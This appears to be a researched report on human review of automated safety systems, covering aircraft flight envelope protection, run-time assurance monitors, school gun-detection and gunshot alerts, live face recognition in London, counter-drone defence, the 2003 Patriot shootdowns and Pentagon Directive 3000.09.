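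Airbus's approach helps a pilot who has to react instantly. If a mountain appears ahead, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can provide, without having to judge how close the plane is to stalling. A pilot without this stall protection has to pull more carefully, and may pull too little or too much.

The case for Boeing's approach is that engineers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, twice the design limit. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone survived. An automatic 2.5 g limit would have made the pull-out longer, but a limit on bank angle might have prevented the roll that led to the dive.

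Qantas 72 shows the danger of a limit that pilots cannot override, since the captain's stick had no effect while the computers were responding to false data. An override would probably not have prevented most of the injuries, because people hit the ceiling before he could have corrected the dive. On the 737 MAX, pilots could override MCAS at any time, but it kept reactivating. Whether a system persists after a pilot corrects it may therefore matter more than whether the pilot can override it. The accident record cannot settle whether pilots should be able to override such limits, because accidents involving them are rare and the aircraft differ in many other ways.

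### Run-time assurance

Flight envelope protection and Auto GCAS are both forms of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks what a pilot or a complex controller does. Hobbs and Li describe the monitor as a "white box", meaning that engineers fully understand how it works.

The method has three parts. The safe set S contains every acceptable state of the aircraft, such as every position outside a no-fly zone. A verified backup controller performs a simple manoeuvre, such as braking or levelling off. A switching rule allows the complex controller's command only if the backup could still keep the aircraft in S afterwards.

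Let B(t, x) be the state t seconds after the backup takes over in state x. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the backup never leaves S:

R = { x : B(t, x) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0 }

Let F(x, u) be the set of all states the aircraft could be in at the next check if it carries out command u. The monitor allows u only if

F(x, u) ⊆ R

Otherwise the backup takes over. If the model is correct and the aircraft starts inside R, it never leaves S, however bad the complex controller's commands are.

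Suppose a drone is flying straight towards a boundary it must not cross. Its backup system brakes at 4 m/s², so the drone needs v² / 8 metres to stop from speed v. The monitor checks every half second. The drone is 70 metres from the boundary, flying at 20 m/s, and its neural network keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed now | 70 m, 20 m/s | 59.75 m, 21 m/s |
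| Distance and speed at the next check if allowed | 59.75 m, 21 m/s | 49 m, 22 m/s |
| Distance then needed to stop | 55.1 m | 60.5 m |
| Monitor's decision | Allow | Brake |

At the second check, the drone is 59.75 metres from the boundary and needs 55.1 metres to stop, so braking stops it 4.6 metres short. If the monitor had only checked whether the drone was outside the forbidden area, it would have allowed the acceleration and intervened too late. Some monitors change the command as little as possible instead of handing over to the backup. At the second check, such a monitor could have braked at about 2.2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

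The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If a tailwind or weak battery reduces braking to 3.5 m/s², the drone needs 63 metres to stop and crosses the boundary by about 3 metres. A position error of 5 metres would also put it over the boundary. Qantas 72 was a failure of this second kind, in which a monitor acting on false data overrode a pilot who was flying safely.

Designers can add margins, but these lead to needless switching. A monitor that assumes braking of only 3 m/s² would require 67 metres instead of 50 at 20 m/s, and would interrupt many harmless flights. The drone may also switch back and forth if the network regains control at once and steers towards the boundary again, so designers usually require the drone to be well inside R before the network takes over. A backup can also be hard to find. A drone can brake and hover, but an aeroplane has to keep moving and may need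 a wide, empty area to circle in.

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for run-time assurance, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised in 2021. Hobbs and Li describe the two versions as the first certification recommendations for this approach. In the standard's architecture, the monitor and backup meet strict safety requirements, while the complex function can meet lower ones. Designers still have to define the safe set for each aircraft and convince the regulator that the model is right.

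### Proving things about a neural network

Engineers can also try to verify the learned component itself. The best-known test case is the set of 45 small neural networks that reproduce the decision table of ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes, and the table more than 2 gigabytes. They use the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft to score five options, from no turn to a strong turn left or right.

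In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about neural networks like those in ACAS Xu. Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we know which case applies to each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex considers the two cases separately only where the answer depends on them, so it can often check every input in a range without trying every combination.

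For example, the researchers proved that most of the networks never recommend continuing without a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. Test flights and simulations can check only individual points in those ranges. Reluplex also found an input for which one network gave advice it should not have given, and some of its checks ran out of time.

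These proofs cover single decisions, but a collision results from a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined the networks over a continuing encounter. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft flying straight, and still found starting positions from which the drone collided. Their result applies to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, not to every later version. The original proofs also assumed exact arithmetic, but a flight computer rounds its numbers, which can change a decision when two scores are almost equal.

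### Learned components in the air

Machine-learning agents have already flown full-size fighters. In tests that ended in 2023, the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force let them fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights. Safety pilots on board could take over but did not need to. In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E controlled by Centaur, Helsing's machine-learning agent for combat beyond visual range. Saab keeps the Gripen's flight-critical software separate from its mission software, so it could add the agent without rewriting the basic flight controls.

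Saab and Helsing reported three flights in that first series, each with a pilot on board. The flights show that such an agent can fly a real fighter, but provide very little evidence of how often it would fail. To show by testing alone that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure. That is more than 100 times the combined hours the A330 and A340 had flown when the Qantas investigators counted them.

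Run-time assurance reduces the burden of verifying a controller because engineers can verify the monitor instead. It helps less with a learned component that detects other aircraft, because if the component misses one, a monitor that relies on its output will not intervene. The designer then needs a second means of detection, such as radar, a transponder signal or a pilot looking out of the window.

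An AI-based traffic detection system may be among the first machine-learning components that a regulator certifies for aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports on several certification projects at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Guillaume Soudain, who manages the agency's AI programme, said that such a system could be certified early in 2026. His forecast does not establish that EASA issued the certificate. The plan also included continuous safety assessment once the system was in service, so approval would not have depended only on tests before certification.

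## Weapon, gunshot and face recognition alerts sent to police

Although Omnilert (2026), an American company that sells gun detection to schools, advertises its product for moments "when every second counts", a person can usually check an alert in the time police take to respond. The software flags a gun in a fraction of a second, and officers take minutes to drive to it, whereas a pilot in a steep dive has only a few seconds to act.

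### From the sensor to the officer

Software searches the signal from a sensor, usually a camera or a microphone, for a pattern and sends any match to a reviewer. A dispatcher sends officers only if the reviewer confirms the match, so in principle there is a human in the loop.

Omnilert claims that its software identifies a weapon in a fraction of a second, that its staff can check the picture in as little as three seconds, and that the system can call the police or lock doors two seconds later. These are the seller's best-case figures, but if they are right and officers arrive six minutes after the call, the three-second check lengthens the response by less than 1%.

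A two-minute check would lengthen a six-minute police response by a third if the dispatcher waited for the result. If the dispatcher sends a car at once and the reviewer checks the alert while the car is on its way, the check adds no delay, but any cancellation must reach the officers before they confront anyone.

For people facing a real gunman, the six minutes are too long. In an FBI study of US attacks between 2000 and 2013, 44 of the 63 attacks whose duration was known ended within five minutes, and 23 of those ended within two. In most such attacks, the police would arrive too late even if nobody checked the alert first. Anything that helps in the first seconds has to be in the building already, such as a door that locks or a warning over the loudspeakers. The speed of these attacks is therefore a better argument for automating door locks than for automating police dispatch.

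### How a camera detects a gun

Omnilert's software runs on a school's existing cameras. It searches individual video frames for people and the objects around them, using a model that the company trained on images. It issues an alert when an object looks enough like a gun. Omnilert says the software also looks for body movements typical of gun violence.

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have connected more than 7,000 cameras. At 15 frames per second, which Omnilert gives as a workable rate, the cameras would produce about nine billion frames a day. One false alert per billion frames would mean about nine false alerts a day.

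A camera also can't see a gun under a jacket. The same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

### The bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, and three friends were sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, waiting for a lift home after football practice. Allen was holding a bag of crisps. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

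| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Officers pointed guns at the students and handcuffed Allen. They found no gun. The lawsuit alleges that they handcuffed and searched all four students, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they detained four and searched one.

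At least five people had looked at the alert before the police set out. Omnilert's own monitoring staff approved the picture within seconds and forwarded it. The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a county police sergeant then spent a minute or two on it and, according to the lawsuit, recognised a bag of crisps. The contrast suggests that a few seconds may be too short for a useful check. The three officials checked the picture well, and they finished 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

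The cancellation failed to stop the response because the principal also had the alert. The district sends alerts to principals for information only, and expects them to contact its safety office if they are worried. According to The Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as another text message, which someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily miss, and the principal noticed it only after speaking to the police.

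The cancellation had closed the alert in Omnilert's system, but the picture was still on the phones of 15 people, ten of them in the police department. Any of them could restart the response with a phone call. By the time the report reached the responding officers, it described a suspicious person with a weapon. The lawsuit also alleges that these officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

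The district responded with more training. The Inspector General recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the company's app instead of text messages. His office could not confirm that staff had received the original training, because the district provided no attendance records.

Training works only if a worried principal remembers the procedure. *Omnilert*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes a stronger safeguard. The dispatch system would record cancellations automatically, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. This safeguard would probably have stopped the Kenwood response, provided the precinct's dispatcher learned that the report came from an Omnilert alert.

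Omnilert now says that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". Taken literally, that would be dangerous if the reviewers had missed a real gun that someone at the school could see. The lawyers' proposal is better on this point because it lets designated reviewers reopen an alert if they agree. Under either rule, a witness who sees a gun can call the police without relying on the software's picture.

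Omnilert's staff checked the Kenwood picture before forwarding it. Its competitor VOLT AI also has a person confirm each threat before its system contacts a school or the emergency services, and VOLT AI's founder says in The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that he does not believe a case like Kenwood could happen with his product. A confirmation step prevents a mistaken response only if the person confirming is right or a later correction reaches everyone who can act.

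Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The Inspector General found none, and noted that the software does not take race into account. That does not rule out bias, because a learned component can make more mistakes with some groups even if race is not an input. A convincing test would compare false alerts per sighting across groups. The district still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

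### Locating a gunshot by sound

Gunshot detection systems use microphones on roofs and lamp posts to cover whole neighbourhoods. The best-known is ShotSpotter, whose maker has been called SoundThinking since 2023. Each microphone records the exact time a bang reaches it. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so if the bang reaches microphone B 0.3 seconds after microphone A, the source is about 103 metres further from B than from A.

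The points that satisfy that condition form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the shot came from where the two cross. Echoes are the main difficulty. If a building blocks the direct path and the sound travels an extra 50 metres by bouncing off a wall, it arrives 0.15 seconds late and shifts the curve.

Fixed rules determine the location, but a learned component helps decide whether the bang was a gun, a firework or a car. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording, looks at its waveform and decides whether to alert the police. The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that, according to a company document, reviewers overrode the software in about 10% of cases.

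So human review changes outcomes, but reviewers have little information. They can't see the street, and even a perfect recording of a gunshot does not show whether anyone is hurt or the shooter is still there.

### What happened after the alerts

Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which the company's reviewers had classified as probable gunshots. The police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them. In 4,556 of those cases, or 10.9%, officers found evidence of a crime involving a gun.

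ShotSpotter replied that its system was 97% accurate across all its customers, a figure checked by a consultancy the company had paid. It also argued that finding no evidence does not mean there was no shot. Neither the 97% figure nor the 10.9% figure measures how often the alerts were right. A gunman can drive away and a revolver leaves no cartridge cases behind, so the share of Chicago alerts set off by gunshots was surely higher than 10.9%. The 97% figure relied on police departments reporting mistakes, and officers who find an empty street usually cannot tell whether the software made one.

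A 2024 audit by New York's Comptroller found much the same pattern. Of 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 to be unfounded (5%). They could not confirm the other 771, which suggests that visiting the scene usually doesn't establish whether a shooting took place.

Even correct alerts might not reduce violence. Eric Piza and colleagues compared areas of Kansas City with gunshot sensors to statistically matched areas without them. Police collected more ballistic evidence, which can help solve crimes, in the areas with sensors, but shootings did not fall there. In a companion study of Chicago, the researchers did not find a reliable reduction in shootings either.

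Answering the alerts also takes officers away from other emergencies. Chicago's police districts adopted ShotSpotter at different times, which let the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimate its effect on response times. They found that after a district adopted it, dispatchers sent officers to urgent emergency calls about one minute later, and the officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty, which supports their explanation that the alerts were using up police time. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

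A 60-second check that removed more of the pointless alerts would probably speed up the police response overall. But to do that, reviewers would need a street camera view, a call from a witness or some other information better than a recording.

### Live face recognition

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a police watchlist. A machine-learning model turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and the software calculates how similar it is to each template on the watchlist. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, nearby officers receive an alert with the camera image and the watchlist picture. An officer compares the two and decides whether to stop the person.

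Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alerts and missed matches to accept. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023. With a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000 people, it recognised 89% of the volunteers on the list and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 passers-by. With 1,000 people on the list, it wrongly flagged one in 60,000, because each passer-by was compared with fewer faces. The Met has since used a threshold of 0.64, which reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people.

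The officer has time to look, because a person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 21 seconds to reach an officer standing 30 metres beyond the camera. If the officer is unsure and lets the person pass, the result is normally one missed arrest, whereas people may die if a school ignores a real gun.

But officers can defer to the software, a form of automation bias. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, near London Bridge after a false match. He told the BBC they held him for about 20 minutes, until he showed a copy of his passport. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, took the Met to court. They lost in April 2026, and the group has supported an attempt to appeal.

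### What the face recognition figures show

The Met's last annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives 962 arrests for that period, and BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. Newer figures are patchier:

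| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, fixed cameras, six-month trial | Over 470,000 | – | 173 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, 2026 | – | 214 | 121 |
| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 (false) | 0 |
| Western Australia, police trial | Over 900,000 | 209 | 79 in the first three months |

The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the carnival figures from Arab 48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026), and the last two rows from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

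After its court victory, the Metropolitan Police said live face recognition had led to more than 2,100 arrests in total, and reported 12 false alerts from over three million faces in the previous year. Biometric Update reports 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests for "last year". The figures probably cover different twelve-month periods. By November 2026 the Met had not published a new annual report, and the government keeps no central record of arrests from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

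Ten false alerts in three million faces is one in 300,000. Officers arrested none of the ten people. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that they let four pass and spoke briefly to the other six, so in this small sample the officer's check stopped fewer than half of the software's mistakes.

Eight of the ten were Black. The Met says that the sample is very small and that no imbalance is statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time; if a fifth were, about once in 13,000 times. A watchlist with many Black people on it would also make false matches with Black passers-by more likely, even if the software worked equally well on every face.

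Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most people flagged in the Met's report were not wanted for arrest. The software may still have identified them correctly, because watchlists also include people who must obey court conditions. At the 2026 carnival, police used the system to identify 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The group's broader objection is to scanning millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, and it would still apply if the software were more accurate or officers were more careful.

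The benefits are also uncertain. An arrest counts as a success in these figures even if the police would soon have found the person anyway. The government notes that crime fell in Croydon while the fixed cameras were there, but without a comparison area this does not show that the cameras caused the fall. Garbett (2026) complains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met has not disclosed the true cost. The railway trial cost over £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time.

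It is also hard for outsiders to judge how well officers check the alerts. The UK's data protection regulator found in 2026 that the Met was not refreshing its officers' training in live face recognition or formally recording who had completed it (*ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, from Biometric Update).

### Why most gun alerts are false

The chance that an alert is correct depends heavily on how common the thing it detects is. Suppose a city's cameras record one million sightings of people a day, and the software gives one false gun alert per 100,000 sightings. Suppose also that a real gun appears once in 1,000 days, and the software detects it 90% of the time.

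In 1,000 days, the software produces 10,000 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 true ones. About one alert in 11,000 is therefore true, although the software is wrong about only one sighting in 100,000. The table shows what would improve this ratio:

| Over 1,000 days | False alerts | True alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Software that detects every gun | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
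| Software with a tenth of the false alerts | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Original software and a reviewer who passes 1% of false alerts and 95% of true ones | 100 | 0.86 | 1 in 118 |
| The same with a second, independent reviewer | 1 | 0.81 | 45% |

One good reviewer improves the ratio more than software with ten times fewer false alerts. A second would do as much again, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake. A second camera angle or a call to someone at the school would help more. (EU law requires two people to confirm certain face recognition matches, for similar reasons.)

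Baltimore County's figures resemble the example. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false alerts a day, and the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of alerts required contacting the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the lawsuit's claim that more than 99% were false positives. The two findings differ slightly, because an alert about a police officer's holstered pistol correctly identifies a gun but doesn't require contacting the police.

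According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert had a 90% confidence rating. Such a score reflects how strongly an image resembles the guns the software was trained on. A reviewer who wrongly takes it to mean that nine in ten such alerts show a gun will trust the alert far too much.

Face recognition alerts in London are right much more often, because people on the watchlist walk past the cameras every day. At the carnival, more than half the alerts led to an arrest. At the railway stations, hardly anyone on the list seems to have passed. At the Met's rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces, scanning 500,000 faces would produce one or two false alerts, and the station trial produced one. The software may have worked about equally well in both places, but an alert at the stations was much less likely to be right.

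### How long a gun alert can wait

In the gun example, human review would be worth a delay of up to 110 seconds, even if each second of delay in a real attack were 100 times as bad as pointing guns at an innocent student. There are about 11,000 false alerts for every true one, and a reviewer removes 99% of them, so review would prevent about 11,000 armed responses to false alerts for each true alert it delayed. The three officials at Kenwood took about 110 seconds to review their alert.

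This leaves out the 5% of real guns that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. Those mistakes could outweigh everything else if an early police response would save many lives, so a reviewer who is unsure should pass the alert on as unconfirmed instead of cancelling it. Reviewers would also have time to work more carefully. At 12 alerts a day and two minutes each, Baltimore County needs only 24 minutes of review a day, although someone has to be available whenever an alert arrives.

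Which steps can run before the review depends on what each does if the alert is false, and on whether anyone can undo it:

| Step | Effect of a false alert | Can it run without review? |
|---|---|---|
| Save the video | A recording that staff can delete | Yes |
| Lock an outside door that still opens from inside | Someone waits outside for a minute or two | Yes, if a person can quickly reopen it |
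| Sound an alarm throughout a school | Hundreds of frightened pupils | No |
| Send a patrol car towards the school | Fewer officers for other emergencies | Only for unusually strong alerts, with the review finishing on the way |
| Stop someone after a face match | An innocent person detained | No |
| Have armed officers confront someone | Possibly a death | No |

Locking a door can also do harm in a real attack by shutting pupils outside with the gunman. A school should decide beforehand which doors lock, and staff need a way to let people in. With 12 false alerts a day across roughly 175 schools, each school's doors would lock by mistake about once every two weeks. That is tolerable for an outside door, but pupils would learn to ignore a full alarm that went off that often.

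A patrol car can set out before anyone has confirmed the alert, but its officers need to know that it is unconfirmed. If the reviewer has not answered by the time the officers arrive, they can watch from a distance, call the school and look at the picture themselves. If they hear shots or see a gun, they can act on that instead of the alert.

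## Defence against drones and missiles

A drone or missile already in flight leaves far less time for human review than most gun alerts, which police can check while a patrol car is on its way. A drone flying at 20 metres per second arrives 50 seconds after sensors detect it one kilometre away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds.

The defenders can't use all of that time, because falling wreckage also kills. Suppose they must stop the drone at least 200 metres from a crowd and the missile at least one kilometre from a ship. The drone passes that point after 40 seconds and the missile after 13. Identifying the object and stopping it take up part of what is left. The table assumes plausible times for both:

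| | Time to the last useful point | Identification | Stopping it | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 20 m/s, radio jammer | 40 s | 15 s | 5 s | 20 s |
| Drone at 20 m/s, interceptor drone with a net | 40 s | 15 s | 30 s | None (5 s too late) |
| Drone at 40 m/s, radio jammer | 20 s | 15 s | 5 s | None |
| Missile at 300 m/s, interceptor missile | 13 s | 5 s | 4 s | 4 s |

A guard has time to approve jamming the slow drone. If the guard waits for identification before launching the interceptor, the net comes too late, but the launch does no harm by itself. If the interceptor takes off at the first detection, identification finishes during the flight, and the guard then has 15 seconds to approve or cancel the capture before the interceptor arrives.

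With the missile, a trained operator could press a button within four seconds but could hardly check whether the computer was right. Detecting it earlier would help. The detection distance that a review requires is:

distance = last useful distance + speed × (identification + stopping + review)

For a ten-second review, that distance is 800 metres for the slow drone, 6.7 kilometres for the missile and 18 kilometres for a missile flying at 900 metres per second. Because the Earth is curved, however, a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. If that missile is flying at 900 metres per second, even a perfect radar would leave a person only about 20 seconds.

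An operator has less time for each missile when several arrive at once. Approving eight interceptions separately, at four seconds each, takes 32 seconds. Approving them as a group takes no longer than approving one, provided that everything in the group is a missile.

### Stopping a drone without hurting anyone

Airports and large events usually combine several sensors to detect drones. Radar detects almost anything that moves, but a bird can look like a small drone on radar. Radio receivers pick up the link between a drone and its pilot and can often locate both, but a drone flying a stored route may transmit nothing. A camera then helps an operator confirm what the object is. Matching a radio signal to a list of known drones takes only fixed rules, while software that distinguishes birds from drones in images usually uses machine learning.

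A jammer blocks the control link, and the drone's programming then determines whether it hovers, lands, flies home or carries on. Other devices imitate the pilot's controller and land the drone at a chosen spot, but only if the device's manufacturer has worked out how that drone model communicates. Nets, guns and lasers also work on drones that emit no radio signals.

Any of these can injure the people below. Ignoring air resistance, a one-kilogram drone that falls from 100 metres hits the ground at 44 metres per second, with more than seven times the energy of a fast-bowled cricket ball. If it was flying at 20 metres per second, it also travels up to 90 metres forward as it falls, which is why the calculation includes a distance of 200 metres between the drone and the crowd.

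Jamming can also block ambulance crews' radios or disturb satellite navigation. In March 2025 several airliners approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington received false collision warnings from TCAS. Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone equipment on a frequency close to the one TCAS uses, although the FAA had warned them about interference.

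Interceptors can miss. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, something hit a house in the village of Wyryki, and a Polish minister said everything pointed to a missile from one of Poland's own jets.

Later that month, drones closed Copenhagen Airport for about four hours. Danish police decided not to shoot them down because of the passengers, parked aircraft and fuel depots below. An airport can respond to a doubtful alert by stopping flights, which is expensive but reversible. Drone sightings at Gatwick in December 2018, for example, led to about 1,000 cancelled or diverted flights. A full stadium has no similar option because the crowd cannot get out in 40 seconds.

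Most drones near stadiums are probably harmless. The National Football League counted 2,845 drones in restricted airspace around its games in the 2023 season, and none attacked the crowd. If a drone is hovering or filming, sending an officer to the pilot is usually safer than bringing it down. The case for acting within seconds is strongest when a drone heads straight for people.

### Who may bring a drone down

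US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so disabling one is a federal crime unless a statute allows it. Jamming is a separate offence. For years only the departments of defence, energy, justice and homeland security had an exemption. In December 2025 Congress extended it to state and local police and prison services through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only approved equipment.

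The World Cup of June and July 2026 largely set the timetable for counter-drone funding and police training. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, awarded $250 million for counter-drone work to the 11 states that were to host matches and to the Washington area, and the FBI gave priority to training police from the host cities. The number of drones police stop at such an event does not show how well they tell dangerous drones from harmless ones, because a tourist's camera drone and an attacker's count equally.

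In Europe, each country decides who may act against drones. British police can interfere with a drone's radio link if a senior officer authorises it. In late 2025, Germany's government proposed letting the federal police jam or shoot down drones and letting the armed forces help them.

The US military has separate powers to protect its bases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment, which is similar to the break-even calculation for human review. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days, and equipment that seems low-risk in tests can get interim approval.

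Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. That makes refusing more work, so doubtful cases will probably be approved more often. The memo does not change the rules for using the equipment against an actual drone, according to the Pentagon statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

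### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In 2003 its computer classified objects on the radar by fixed rules about features such as speed and flight path, and used no machine learning. In automatic mode the system fired unless the crew stopped it, while in semi-automatic mode the crew had to give the command to fire.

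During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft:

| Date | Aircraft | What the Patriot took it for | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2003 | British Tornado returning to Kuwait | A missile that homes in on radars | 2 |
| 2 April 2003 | US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq | A ballistic missile | 1 |

Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

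In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into a Patriot battery's firing on a Tornado aircraft. The Patriot's display showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because of an electrical fault. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at it, and chose to do so.

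The board found that the computer's criteria covered radar-homing missiles from all over the world and should have been limited to those Iraq might have used. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

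A minute is much longer than the four seconds in the missile example, and enough for a short radio call. But the crew had no independent information to check the computer's answer against, so a longer review would have helped only because that answer was about to change.

There was less time in the second case. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, recounts in his book *Army of None* that the officers in charge ordered the battery to ready its launchers so that it could fire if they decided it should. They did not order it to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, and the computer fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

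In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time. But the board found that they had operated largely automatically, in a way meant for heavy missile attacks, while many friendly aircraft were flying. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or some 4,600 for each missile engaged.

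Patriot batteries wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft and stopped nine missiles, or roughly one aircraft lost for every four or five missiles stopped. The two shootdowns occurred in 41,000 sorties, a rate of one in 20,500, which might look excellent in a test. The true error rate was higher because many of those flights never came near a Patriot. Automatic fire might have been worth that risk if there had been 900 missiles and the same number of flights.

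The board recommended giving operators more control, which required changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for more reliable ways to identify friendly aircraft and for better sharing of the air picture between units.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the directive, has analysed its first major update. On 13 August 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the version of 25 January 2023, with no later changes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which made it due by 3 September. Readers who rely on the exact wording may need to check for a later version.

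The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. A system is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator approves the interception of eight identified missiles, but not when the operator tells the computer to shoot at anything that behaves like a missile.

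Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons do not, and neither do three kinds of autonomous system, all of which may target only materiel, meaning military equipment:

| Exempt use | Must an operator supervise? | Only against time-critical or saturation attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Local defence of staffed bases and of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | Yes | Yes |
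| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Yes | No |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic action such as jamming | No | No |

A time-critical attack leaves too little time for the usual decision, and a saturation attack involves more weapons than the defenders could handle one by one. The exemption removes only the senior review, so exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If they cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, they must end it or get further input from an operator.

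The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Legislation recorded by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. Outsiders have few other ways to follow the process, since in 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

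### Should defence be an exception?

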